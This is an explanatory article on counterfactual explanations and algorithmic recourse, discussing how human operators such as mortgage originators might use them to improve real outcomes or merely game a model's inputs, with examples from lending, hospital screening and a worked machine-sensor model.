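# Counterfactual explanations and the gaming of model inputs by human overseers

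## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what can an overseer do with one?

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest or easiest change to a model's inputs that would have changed its decision. Researchers devised it for people subject to automated decisions. An applicant who fails a credit check, for instance, could learn what income would have been enough. The people who run and supervise a model can use the same information. Some of them also control its inputs, and they can respond by changing the real-world outcome the model predicts or by changing only the inputs.

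One working example comes from American mortgage lending. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, runs an automated underwriting system called Loan Product Advisor. A loan originator, who puts the application together, enters the borrower's income, debts, assets and loan amount, and the system returns a risk class of "Accept" or "Caution". Since October 13, 2024, some Caution loans have come back with an extra message. In one example from Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor (LPA) Feedback Message Updates* (2024), the originator has entered an income of $10,000 and debts of $4,500, a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. According to the message, documenting another $460 of income, which would lower the ratio to about 43%, may help the loan meet the guidelines. Similar messages suggest borrowing $6,000 less or documenting another $75,700 in reserves. The originator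 can then change the entry and resubmit.

According to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ*, only loans that are already close to passing receive these messages, the originator decides which of them to act on, if any, and resubmitting does not guarantee an Accept. Freddie Mac's *A New Day for LPA* explains that originators often do not ask about all of a borrower's assets, and the messages are meant to prompt them to go back and look. But there are several ways to find the $460, and all of them change the ratio. The borrower may have a second job that nobody recorded, or the originator may count a bonus that is unlikely to recur or enter income that nobody earned. The borrower may also take on extra hours, which is the only one of these options that changes the borrower's finances.

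Freddie Mac's *Reducing Risk and Costs While Advancing Efficiency* (2026) credits the messages with helping lenders deliver an additional 75,000 loans over the past year, more than a third of them for first-time buyers. It also reports slightly lower debt-to-income ratios and higher credit scores across the loans Freddie Mac now buys. The loan count comes with no repayment record, and the ratios and scores describe applications, so these figures cannot show whether the borrowers who passed on a second submission are keeping up their payments.

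### Outcome, score and feature

The outcome, written as Y in formulas, is the real state of affairs that a model predicts, here whether the borrower will repay. A lender cares about the outcome but cannot observe it on the day of the decision, so it bases the decision on a score, which is the model's prediction of the outcome. The model computes the score from features, which are inputs such as income or debt.

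Write x for the features of a case, h(x) for its score and t for the threshold that the score has to reach. The model accepts the case if h(x) ≥ t. For a case that falls short, a counterfactual explanation is the x′ that solves this problem:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≥ t

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from the present features to the new ones. Freddie Mac's messages are similar but simpler: each one gives roughly how far a single entry falls short when the other entries are held fixed. The problem does not include the outcome Y, so a solution must change the model's decision at the lowest cost but need not make repayment more likely.

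The term "counterfactual explanation" and its usual form come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an article on European data protection law. Its standard example is an applicant who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) traces the idea back to 2014 work by Martens and Provost, who explained how a system classified a document by finding the parts of the input whose removal would have changed the decision.

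To compute an explanation, Wachter and colleagues held a trained model fixed and searched for the altered input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises the gap between the model's output f(x′) and the target y′. The second measures the distance from the original case x. They repeated the search with larger values of λ until the output was close enough to the target. For d, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and added up the results, because minimising this kind of distance tends to leave most features unchanged. They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The network had 941 weights, but the explanation for one student fitted in a line: with an exam score of 34 instead of 39, the prediction would have been average.

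Counterfactual explanations caught on partly because they are short. They also suggest something an applicant can do, which other methods often do not. Many of those methods assign each feature an importance weight, but as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, an applicant who learns that income and loan amount mattered most still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, or both, or neither. A firm can also give counterfactual explanations without disclosing its model. Wachter and colleagues presented this as an answer to companies that feared for their trade secrets or expected applicants to game the system. They argued that counterfactuals were less likely than full disclosure to allow gaming, as long as there were reasonable limits on how many a firm had to supply.

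They also made clear that such an explanation describes the model and may not describe the world. In one of their examples, a woman trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he had been born in June, she would not trust him" correctly explains her belief but is no guide to his honesty. They didn't build a causal model of how features affect one another or the outcome, arguing that accurate ones are hard to make and that the explanations were useful without them. That is a fair defence when the aim is to find out why a decision went the way it did, but a weaker one when someone treats the explanation as advice.

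### Advice a person can act on

Some explanations from the law school network were useless as advice. For one black student, the smallest change that produced an average prediction was a higher exam score together with being white. The student can't change race, but the explanation exposes a bias in the model, which is useful to anyone who wants to challenge it.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) deals with this by adding a constraint to the problem above, so that x′ must be reachable through changes open to the person. For example, age cannot change, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The method produces a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision. The paper uses "recourse" for a person's ability to change a decision by altering features within their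 control, though the word now commonly means the advice itself.

Being able to change a feature does not mean that changing it will affect the outcome, as the flipsets in the paper illustrate. In one item, a loan applicant in a German data set would borrow $912 instead of the $7,432 requested, repay it over 7 months instead of 36, and get a telephone. A smaller loan is plausibly easier to repay. Having a telephone may have been a sign of a settled household in the data, but it is hard to see how buying one would help anyone make a payment. In one row of another flipset, for a 28-year-old, the number of payments 60 to 89 days late rises from zero to one.

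Ustun and colleagues distinguished features with a causal link to creditworthiness, such as income, from "ancillary" ones that are easy to manipulate, such as a social media presence. They also warned that a borrower likely to default could be harmed if following a flipset secured the loan without improving their ability to repay it. They proposed filtering the flipset to keep only actions likely to change the true outcome as well as the predicted one.

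### Acceptance, improvement and gaming

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, improvement and gaming, using the example of a hospital that wants to keep out visitors who have Covid. For visitors without a recent test, a model predicts infection from facts such as vaccination and symptoms. Acceptance is a favourable decision by the model, which lets the visitor in whether or not they are infected. Improvement is a change that makes the outcome itself better, as when a visitor gets vaccinated some weeks ahead and so is less likely to carry the virus. Gaming is a change that makes the model's prediction more favourable without making the outcome better. A visitor who takes cough drops before arriving has gamed the model, even if they only wanted to soothe a sore throat, because the definition does not require an intent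 to deceive.

Vaccination is a cause feature, one that influences the outcome, which here is infection. A cough is an effect feature, one that the outcome influences. It only indicates infection, so suppressing it does not treat the infection. König and colleagues note that effect features can be highly predictive and that a model that ignored them would often be less accurate. They add that gaming is not always wrong, since some models are used for morally questionable purposes.

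Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people treat it as a target. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, apply this to credit, where an applicant might open dummy card accounts to raise their credit score without becoming any better able to repay.

Theorists have often assumed which of the two responses, gaming or improvement, occurs. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) makes the assumptions explicit. In the standard model of gaming, no feature causes the outcome, so changing the features can never be an improvement. In a well-known model of improvement, people can change only their underlying effort, not the features directly, so nobody can game. Neither model fits a mortgage file, because some of its features affect repayment while others are only correlated with it,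 and because someone has to type all of them in.

The definitions do not handle corrections well. Suppose the originator types in a second job that the borrower held all along. The score goes up and the borrower's prospects are unchanged, which is gaming under a literal reading of the definition. But the earlier entry was incomplete and the new score is more accurate, so the change is better described as a correction. On a resubmitted file, though, a correction and an invention can look the same, because in both cases a number has changed and the loan now passes.

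### How an operator differs from a decision subject

The recourse literature is mostly about the decision subject, the person or thing the model scores. An overseer is a person responsible for checking a model's outputs or deciding what to do with them. An operator is an overseer who also enters, selects or edits the inputs, as the loan originator does.

An overseer has several legitimate uses for a counterfactual explanation. One is what Wachter and colleagues call a guided audit. If a $460 difference in income would change the decision, the overseer knows to recheck the income entry. If a change to the race or telephone entry would change it, the overseer has a reason to distrust the model. The overseer can also pass on good advice, such as applying for a smaller loan. Operators can do all of this too, and they can also change the entry themselves.

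This last option is more tempting for originators than for applicants. An applicant sees an explanation once or twice, while an originator sees them file after file and can learn which entries tip a decision and by how much. The safeguard Wachter and colleagues had in mind, a limit on the number of explanations per applicant, therefore does little to restrain someone who handles hundreds of applicants. An originator can also learn the same thing through repeated attempts on a single file. Fannie Mae, the other large government-sponsored buyer of American mortgages, lists an excessive number of automated underwriting submissions as a warning sign in *Mortgage Fraud Prevention*, but cautions that a red flag does not by itself establish fraudulent intent.

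The operator can also change the record without changing the facts it describes. Income is a cause feature, and an applicant who wants more of it usually has to earn it. The operator can just edit the income field on a form, which is gaming even though income itself affects repayment. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* (2026) describes a check for one edit to the record. Fannie Mae's underwriting system returns a warning when a resubmission changes the property from an investment to the borrower's main home, and it asks the lender to confirm that the earlier entry was a mistake or to obtain a detailed explanation. The warning is evidence that Fannie Mae thinks this edit is worth screening for, but it doesn't show how often the edit is false.

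The cost c(x, x′) represents the effort of the person who makes the change, which for an operator may be a few keystrokes and some risk of discovery. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026), which considered changes made by decision subjects, found that minimising the individual's cost neglects hidden costs that recourse imposes on others. The gap between the individual's cost and the total cost is likely to be wider when the person making the change does not live with the result. A borrower suffers from an unaffordable loan, but an originator whose pay depends on closing loans may be unaffected by whether the borrower repays or defaults. The lender keeps some stake because Freddie Mac can require it to buy back loans of unacceptable quality, but this is more an incentive to keep the file in order than to see the loan repaid.

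Gaming is not inevitable. Operators work under rules and audits, many care about the people whose files they handle, and they may have learned from experience things about who repays that the model does not capture.

### The claims to test

The case for concern is a chain of four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. No study appears to have tested the whole chain by giving counterfactual explanations to operators who control the inputs and then measuring the real outcome, so each claim has to be assessed separately, using evidence from different settings.

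1. The explanation points at gameable features. This fails if the model reads only cause features and someone verifies every entry.
2. People follow it. An originator may ignore the message, or use it only to look for income that the borrower really has.
3. The outcome fails to improve. Some of those who follow the advice will borrow less or save more, and be safer borrowers for it.
4. Oversight suffers. The score stops tracking the outcome in the cases people have adjusted, and those who rely on the overseer take a rise in acceptances for a rise in quality.

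## Why can following the explanation raise the score and leave the outcome unchanged?

Developers train a predictive model to be accurate on past cases, so the model gives weight to features that improve its accuracy, whether they cause the outcome, result from it, or only share a cause with it. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) points out that a feature with no influence on the outcome can still influence the prediction, so changing that feature may change only the prediction. In the paper's example, an insurer's model predicts lower risk for minivan owners because defensive drivers tend to own minivans. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better prediction without driving any more safely.

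Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a medical case in which they knew every cause. They generated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to predict kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions. In the simulation, diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but diabetes was not one of the model's inputs. The model still predicted well. When comparing a patient who had the disease with one who did not, it gave the first a higher risk about 80% of the time. Its most important feature was the insulin prescription, which has no effect on the disease. Taking patients off insulin would lower their predicted risk without preventing kidney disease, and would probably make them sicker. Smoking does cause the disease but counted least, because it acts through hypertension, which the model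 already included. The study computed importance weights, not counterfactual explanations, but a counterfactual search on the same model would draw on the same patterns. It would probably find that stopping insulin lowers the predicted risk a lot and giving up smoking lowers it very little.

Features that are effects of the outcome are often the best predictors, because they reflect all its causes, including those nobody recorded. In König and colleagues' simulation of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid, vaccination status matched infection status for 91% of visitors, and symptom status matched it for 95%. A model fitted to 2,000 simulated visitors admitted everyone without symptoms and turned away everyone with them, vaccinated or not. The simulation assigned a cost of 0.1 to suppressing symptoms and 0.5 to getting vaccinated, so suppressing symptoms was the lowest-cost way to be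 admitted. Among the visitors who did this, the model's accuracy fell from about 95% to about 5%, and the 5% were uninfected people it had originally turned away by mistake.

### A machine and its sensor

A smaller example makes it possible to calculate both the model's figure and the true one. Suppose a factory wants to know whether a machine is sound. Soundness Y depends on maintenance M and on luck, and a sensor gives a reading S that depends on soundness and on measurement error:

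Y = M + noise

S = Y + noise

M and the two noise terms are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The machine counts as sound if Y is zero or above, but nobody can observe Y directly. The equations follow an example in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), where a psychiatric facility estimates a patient's risk of self-harm from a general risk score and a quick examination of the day's mood. The machine and the prices below are additions for illustration.

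Maintenance and the sensor differ from Y by the same amount on average, so the best estimate of Y is their average, (M + S)/2. The machine passes if this estimate is at least zero, which means it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. The sensor is the more useful feature. A model's average squared error is 2/3 with the sensor alone, 1 with maintenance alone, and 1/2 with both. Removing the sensor to prevent tampering would double the error.

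Suppose a neglected machine has M = −1 and S = −1. The estimate is −1 and the machine has about an 8% chance of being sound, so it fails. Someone can raise the sensor reading by hand or do some maintenance. In this example, each unit of change to the sensor costs 1, and each unit of maintenance costs either 1.5 or 3.

| Action | Model's chance that the machine is sound | True chance | Cost if maintenance is 1.5 a unit | Cost if maintenance is 3 a unit |
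|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the sensor reading by 2 by hand | 50% | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| One unit of maintenance | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two units of maintenance | 92% | 92% | 3 | 6 |

Changing the sensor reading does not change the machine. If someone turns the reading up to 10, the model's figure rises to almost 100%, but the true chance stays at 8%. Maintenance changes the machine itself, which also raises the sensor reading, so one unit of maintenance raises the model's figure as much as adding two units to the reading.

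### Three ways to choose the advice

Whether an explanation recommends maintenance or a change to the sensor depends on the optimisation problem behind it. A plain counterfactual explanation looks for the lowest-cost x′ with h(x′) ≥ t, and it assumes that a person can change any feature without affecting the others. Under that assumption, the machine needs either two units of maintenance at 1.5 each, for a total cost of 3, or two units on the sensor, for a total cost of 2, so the explanation recommends the sensor.

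Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that when people change one thing, other things change too. In their example, a bank requires that salary plus five times the account balance come to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short. Under a plain counterfactual explanation, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this population save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these are enough. The $25,000 raise in the plain explanation is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

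Following the advice can also change other inputs in ways that cancel the benefit. A farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill because the model predicts a higher yield at higher elevation also moves it somewhere colder, and the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues proved that changing only the features named in a plain counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the expected result only if those features don't affect the others.

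Their alternative, causal recourse, searches over actions. It needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that gives each variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term. An action a fixes one or more features at chosen values, and the notation do(a) marks that someone set those values and did not merely observe them. Write X′ for the features after the action. In the form that König and colleagues gave it in 2025, which allows for uncertainty, causal recourse solves

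minimise c(x, a) subject to P(h(X′) ≥ t | x, do(a)) ≥ η

where η is the required probability of acceptance. The calculation has three steps. It recovers the noise terms from the case as it stands, replaces the equations of the features that the person will change, and then runs the equations forward with the same noise. For the machine, S − M = 0, so luck and measurement error must cancel out. Setting M to 0 and keeping the noise gives S = 0, and the machine passes after one unit of maintenance. At 1.5 a unit this is cheaper than tampering, so causal recourse recommends maintenance.

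When maintenance costs 3 a unit, causal recourse recommends tampering. Its constraint doesn't include Y, so it recommended maintenance at the lower unit cost only because that was the less costly way to pass. Plain counterfactual explanations recommend tampering whenever a unit of maintenance costs more than 1, and causal recourse does so whenever it costs more than 2. Including side effects therefore makes gaming less attractive relative to real work but doesn't rule it out.

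Improvement-focused causal recourse, the method that König and colleagues proposed in 2022, puts the outcome into the constraint. With Y′ for the outcome after the action, and Y′ = 1 for a good one, it solves

minimise c(x, a) subject to P(Y′ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

where γ is the required probability of improvement. Tampering leaves the chance of a sound machine at 8%, so it fails the constraint for any γ above 8% however cheap it is. Only maintenance remains. One unit is enough for γ = 50%. For γ = 95% the machine needs about 2.2 units, which cost about 3.2 at the lower price and 6.5 at the higher one.

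The method has two versions. The individualised version uses the full set of equations and everything known about the case. The subpopulation version needs only the causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences) and the assumption that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones. It estimates the average effect of an action among cases that match on every feature the action cannot affect. For a visitor considering vaccination, this might be everyone in the same postcode, regardless of the visitor's own symptoms. The subpopulation version gives more cautious advice for this machine, about 2.6 units of maintenance to reach 95%, because it leaves out the machine's own sensor reading.

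### What happened in simulations

König and colleagues compared the three methods on four simulated data sets, with 10 runs of 200 individuals each. Two data sets were abstract and had three features. All three features were causes of the outcome in the first, while one was an effect of the outcome in the second. The third data set simulated an employer predicting programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the fourth simulated Covid screening. For causal and improvement-focused recourse, they ran both versions and set the required probability at levels from 75% to 95%. The table gives the share of people whose outcome was good after they followed the advice.

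| Data set | Plain counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 43–49% | 75–95% |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 19–25% | 69–96% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 93–98% |
| Covid screening | 0% | 0–1% | 61–95% |

König and colleagues describe the improvement rates of the first two methods as close to zero wherever gaming was possible and worthwhile. This is right for the programmers and the hospital visitors, but in the abstract data set with one effect feature, 17% to 25% improved, which is low but not close to zero.

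In the programming case, both acceptance-focused methods recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding commits (saved changes to code). The model then accepted all of the applicants, but none had become qualified. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. König and colleagues set the effort for each action themselves, assigning 0.0001 to a commit and 5 to a step of education or experience, so 50,000 commits took as much effort as one step. The very low value for a commit is realistic because some tools generate daily commits automatically, as König and colleagues noted in 2025. But the simulation assumed that gaming was easy, so it cannot show how common easy gaming is. It also had every applicant follow the advice. The results therefore support the claims that explanations can recommend changing gameable features and that the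 outcome then fails to improve, but they don't show that real people follow such advice.

In the data set where every feature was a cause, nobody could game the model, yet fewer than half of those who followed a plain counterfactual explanation or causal recourse ended up with a good outcome. Both methods look for the smallest change that reaches the threshold, and a person who has just reached a threshold of 50% has about an even chance of a good outcome, as does the machine after one unit of maintenance. An overseer who sees a batch of cases pass on resubmission should expect many of them to be borderline, even if everyone did honest work.

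### From improvement to acceptance

An applicant who earns a degree also wants the model to accept them afterwards. König and colleagues derived a minimum for the probability of acceptance η:

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

The derivation assumes that the average score after the action equals the true probability of improvement γ. Accepted cases have scores of at most 1 and rejected cases have scores of at most t, so γ can be no larger than η + (1 − η)t. Solving for η gives the bound. If the target improvement probability is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, the model will accept at least 90% of those who follow the advice. If the target is only 0.5, the bound is zero and guarantees no acceptances.

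The assumption holds for actions on causes because these actions don't change the relation between features and outcome. After real maintenance, (M + S)/2 is still the best estimate of soundness, but after tampering it is far too high. For the subpopulation version, an accurate ordinary model is enough if there are no hidden common causes and the new feature values resemble cases in the training data. The individualised version needs a special model that also uses the old features and the action taken, because the new features alone may not show that somebody has improved. In the simulations, the ordinary models still accepted at least 81% of the people who followed individualised advice.

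### The causal graph is rarely available

König and colleagues concede that causal graphs and structural models are rarely available and that the assumption of no hidden common causes is hard to test. Four years later, *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still describes the knowledge needed for a fully individual calculation as "almost never available to us". Avasarala and colleagues tested their own causal method on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. They assumed a graph over six combined features, estimated the strength of each arrow by regression, and left uncertainty about the graph to later work.

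More data will not necessarily show which way the causal arrows run. Records of M, Y and S from a million machines would look exactly the same if sensor readings determined soundness and soundness determined maintenance. An engineer knows that the arrows run the other way because they know how a sensor works.

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, measured how this kind of ambiguity affects advice. In their mortgage illustration, it is unclear from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either assumption fails under the other, but a somewhat harder action that changes both savings and debt works under both. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, they looked for actions that would succeed under every causal graph compatible with the data. They found one for 341 people, and it reversed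 the decision for 251 of them. When they required success under only 80% of the graphs, they found actions for 436 people. All 436 actions passed the method's own check, but only 184 worked.

Whether a method can find advice also depends on what the applicant can change. In a partly simulated loan problem, Li and colleagues found advice for more than 90% of applicants when people could raise their savings directly. When they could not, the stricter method found advice for 20% under a family of four graphs and for about 2% under a family of eight. These figures are only for acceptance, so causal advice is fragile even without the further requirement that it improve the outcome.

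The objection is strong against improvement-focused recourse as a formula for exact probabilities, but weaker against the idea behind it. Using a plain counterfactual explanation as advice also relies on causal assumptions. It assumes that features do not affect one another and that whatever moves the score is worth changing, and these assumptions are usually false. König and colleagues proposed a less demanding option in 2021, which keeps the ordinary acceptance target but allows only actions on causes of the outcome. This restriction rules out no action that would help, and it does not require the equation for the outcome. Their proof that such advice improves the outcome assumes a perfect predictor and a stable relation between features and outcome, so the advice would sometimes fail in practice. But someone who knows only that sensors do not affect a machine's condition could apply the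 restriction and would no longer recommend tampering with them.

### Honest advice costs more to follow

In the programming simulation, causal recourse usually cost applicants between 0.1 and 0.3, and improvement-focused recourse cost between 4.7 and 11.2. In the Covid simulation, improvement-focused recourse typically cost two or three times as much as causal recourse. An exception was the data set with three features and one effect, where improvement-focused advice with a 75% target cost about 2.1, slightly less than causal recourse at the same target. In general, an applicant who only wants to be accepted does better with the gaming advice as long as the model stays the same.

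König and colleagues answer that gaming the model, though easier, is less secure. If the lender or employer guarantees acceptance to anyone who follows gaming advice, it commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may spend effort on something that stops working once the developers refit the model. This argument is persuasive for a job applicant who may have to reapply in a year, but much less so for an operator who needs one file to pass this afternoon.

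Improvement-focused recourse also leaves the easier option open. It changes what the explanation recommends but not the model, because a redesign would make the model less accurate. The sensor still counts for half of the machine's estimate, and an operator who has learned this from earlier cases can turn the dial whatever the latest explanation recommends.

### When the overseer needs to see how to game the model

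One objection to filtered advice is that it hides part of the model. If changing a sensor reading alone can reverse the decision, an honest explanation should reveal that. König and colleagues considered this objection in 2021 and distinguished two purposes for explanations. Someone auditing or contesting a decision needs an explanation that is as faithful to the model as possible, while someone seeking a better decision needs advice that reflects how the world works. König and colleagues recommended giving applicants the advice that leads to improvement, with a guarantee, and supplying the audit explanation on request.

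The separation works for applicants, who mostly want one or the other, but not for operators. An operator responsible for checking the machine model has to find out that the sensor alone can flip the verdict, because the audit should uncover that weakness. But the operator then also knows exactly how to tamper, and has access to the dial.

Gaming a model can also be justified, as König and colleagues accept. They describe a person refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. No improving action, such as getting vaccinated, addresses that refusal. König and colleagues suggest also explaining that a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk, so that the person can contest the decision. An overseer facing such a case might reasonably alter an input to stop the model from doing harm. Improvement-focused recourse does not help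 judge such a case, because it assumes that the outcome the model predicts is the right basis for the decision.

An operator can record maintenance that nobody did, just as an applicant can enter false income on a mortgage form. In practice the model would probably read a maintenance log, and a log entry is an effect of the work, or of somebody's wish to have the machine pass. If the operator of the neglected machine records one false unit of maintenance, the model's figure rises only to 24%, because the sensor reading is still low, and the machine does not pass. With two false units, the figure reaches 50% and the machine passes with a true chance of 8%. Advice to act only on causes is therefore safe only if somebody verifies that the recorded action took place. The sensor gives some protection against a false log, which is a reason to keep it in the model even though operators can tamper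 with it too.

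## When does a person who sees the explanation choose gaming over improvement?

An explanation that shows which input to manipulate matters only if someone then manipulates it. Strategic classification, the study of models whose subjects change their features in response to the decision rule, assumes that people weigh the burden of each change against the value of being accepted and choose the option with the greatest net benefit. Most results in the field are theorems and simulations about people who calculate well, so they show which behavior the incentives favor but not how often real people act on those incentives.

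### The designer and the person scored

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set up a game with two players. The designer moves first and publishes a rule f, which returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The person whom the rule scores can then change their features from x to x′, and picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Game theorists call this choice the best response. Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (1) is worth 2, so a rejected person changes their inputs only if some accepted x′ costs less than 2, and then chooses the accepted x′ with the lowest cost. Someone the rule already accepts changes nothing.

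A counterfactual explanation also gives the accepted x′ that takes the least effort to reach. If the explanation measures effort the way the person would, they don't have to calculate x′ themselves and only have to decide whether acceptance is worth the effort.

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The designer's payoff is the share of decisions that match each person's true class before any change, so every change counts as gaming, even if a child reads the books and does better at school.

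The designer can defend the rule by raising the threshold by the most that people can profitably add to their scores. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that, with linear rules and costs, this restores exactly the decisions the original rule would have made if nobody had responded. But some people who would have passed without changing their inputs must now bear the cost of changing them. In the machine example, suppose that passing is worth 2, a unit of tampering costs 1 and maintenance costs 3. Operators will add up to 2 to the sensor reading, which raises the estimate by up to 1, so the factory has to move the pass mark from 0 to 1. Operators whose machines score between 0 and 1 must then tamper to pass.

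### One explanation or the whole rule

The people in this game know the whole rule. Someone with a single counterfactual explanation knows one point that the rule accepts, and it may not be the easiest one for them to reach, because the explanation relies on an assumed cost function. An applicant told to earn more may find it much easier to pay off a credit card. If they knew the full rule, they could work out whether that would be enough.

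A few more explanations can close this gap. Suppose a linear rule adds up d features, each with its own weight, and compares the total with a threshold. The points that just pass form a flat boundary, and d of them in general position are enough to determine it. Messages like Freddie Mac's, which give the shortfall in one entry with the others held fixed, would supply these points. For the neglected machine, the messages would be to raise the sensor entry by 2 or the maintenance entry by 2. Because the shortfalls are equal, the weights are too, and the two messages reveal the rule. In general, a feature that has to move half as far has twice the weight. A curved boundary takes more explanations, but an operator who handles similar cases every day needs to know only the part near those cases.

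In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) warn that an adversary could reconstruct an entire policy by posing as many different applicants, so they cap the number of distinct explanations a decision maker gives out.

Keeping the rule secret does not reliably prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Secrecy can also hurt the designer, according to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021). A designer who hides the rule usually still prepares for people to respond to the true rule, but people respond to their own estimate of it, and even small errors in that estimate can make the rule far less accurate.

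### Which effort a scoring rule can bring about

Kleinberg and Raghavan dropped the assumption that every response is gaming and asked when a designer can get people to put in the kind of effort the designer wants. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and students can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, students do best by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of either shortcut earns 3, so students do best by studying. Matching an hour of study would take 80 minutes of shortcuts, 40 cheating and 40 copying.

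More generally, a designer can induce a kind of effort exactly when no mix of other efforts would produce features at least as good with less total effort. If such a mix exists, a person who cares only about the score will use it whatever the weights, because the rule depends on the features and not on how the person got them. If none exists, some set of weights makes the desired effort the most efficient way to raise the score. The proof uses linear programming duality, which makes the search for an easier substitute and the search for suitable weights two forms of one problem. It also shows that a weighted sum of the features can induce any effort that a more complicated rule can, as long as higher features never lower the score under that rule.

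Adjusting the weights cannot always make operators choose maintenance over gaming. Maintenance raises both the maintenance log and the sensor reading, but an operator can imitate one unit of it by making a false log entry and tampering with the dial. Suppose a unit of maintenance takes 3 units of effort, tampering takes 1 and a false entry takes 0.1, so the imitation takes 1.1. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, no rule based on the log and the reading can then make maintenance the better choice for an operator who cares only about passing. A false entry would have to take at least 2 units of effort to change this.

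### Designing for improvement takes causal knowledge

The teacher knows that studying produces learning and cheating doesn't, but a lender with a table of past loans often doesn't know which actions lead to real improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a rule's effect as the average outcome after people respond to the rule minus the average before. The rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

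A list of the model's features is not enough to tell whether people will game the model or improve. One of Miller and colleagues' examples has a cause, an outcome and a reading of the outcome, as the machine does, and its rule uses only the reading. People in that example still improve if changing the cause and the reading together takes less effort than forcing the reading alone.

Miller and colleagues' main theorem shows that any procedure that takes data and costs, and either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists, can also be used to recover the causal graph. For example, savings and debt may be linked without anyone knowing which affects the other. Suppose low debt is the outcome and the costs are set so that people can change only their savings. Some rule will then encourage improvement if savings affect debt, but none will if debt affects savings, so the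 procedure's result reveals the direction of causation. Repeating this for each linked pair gives the direction of every arrow in the graph. Data on past cases generally cannot reveal these directions, so no procedure can design for improvement from such data alone. The theorem assumes that some change to a cause always improves its effect on average. Miller and colleagues add that good incentives are still possible, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

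Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, experiment with the decision rule. The designer first applies a rule that rewards no features, then rewards each visible feature in turn, with a different group of people each time, and compares the average outcomes. With d visible features, d + 1 rules are enough to estimate which weights raise outcomes most, even if the designer doesn't know people's options or the hidden features. During the experiment, the designer makes worse decisions and has to wait for the outcomes, so the method is better suited to short loans, where outcomes appear quickly, than to careers.

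Shavit and colleagues also show that three reasonable aims can conflict: improving outcomes, predicting them accurately and recovering the true causal weights. In their example, a car insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. A discount for car owners leads people to buy new cars and drive carefully to protect them, but the insurer then undercharges people who already owned cars and are no safer than before. Minivan ownership helps the insurer predict accidents but doesn't make anyone safer. Training for a motorcycle licence teaches people something that reduces accidents, so the licence's true causal weight is positive. But the training also makes people reckless, and a discount for licence holders would increase accidents overall.

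The conflict arises because the insurer cannot see an important cause. If it could see every feature that affects accidents, the true causal weights would predict accurately and reward only changes that make accidents less costly. Shavit and colleagues state that these weights then satisfy all three aims. But under their formula, the weights that improve outcomes most also depend on which features people can easily change.

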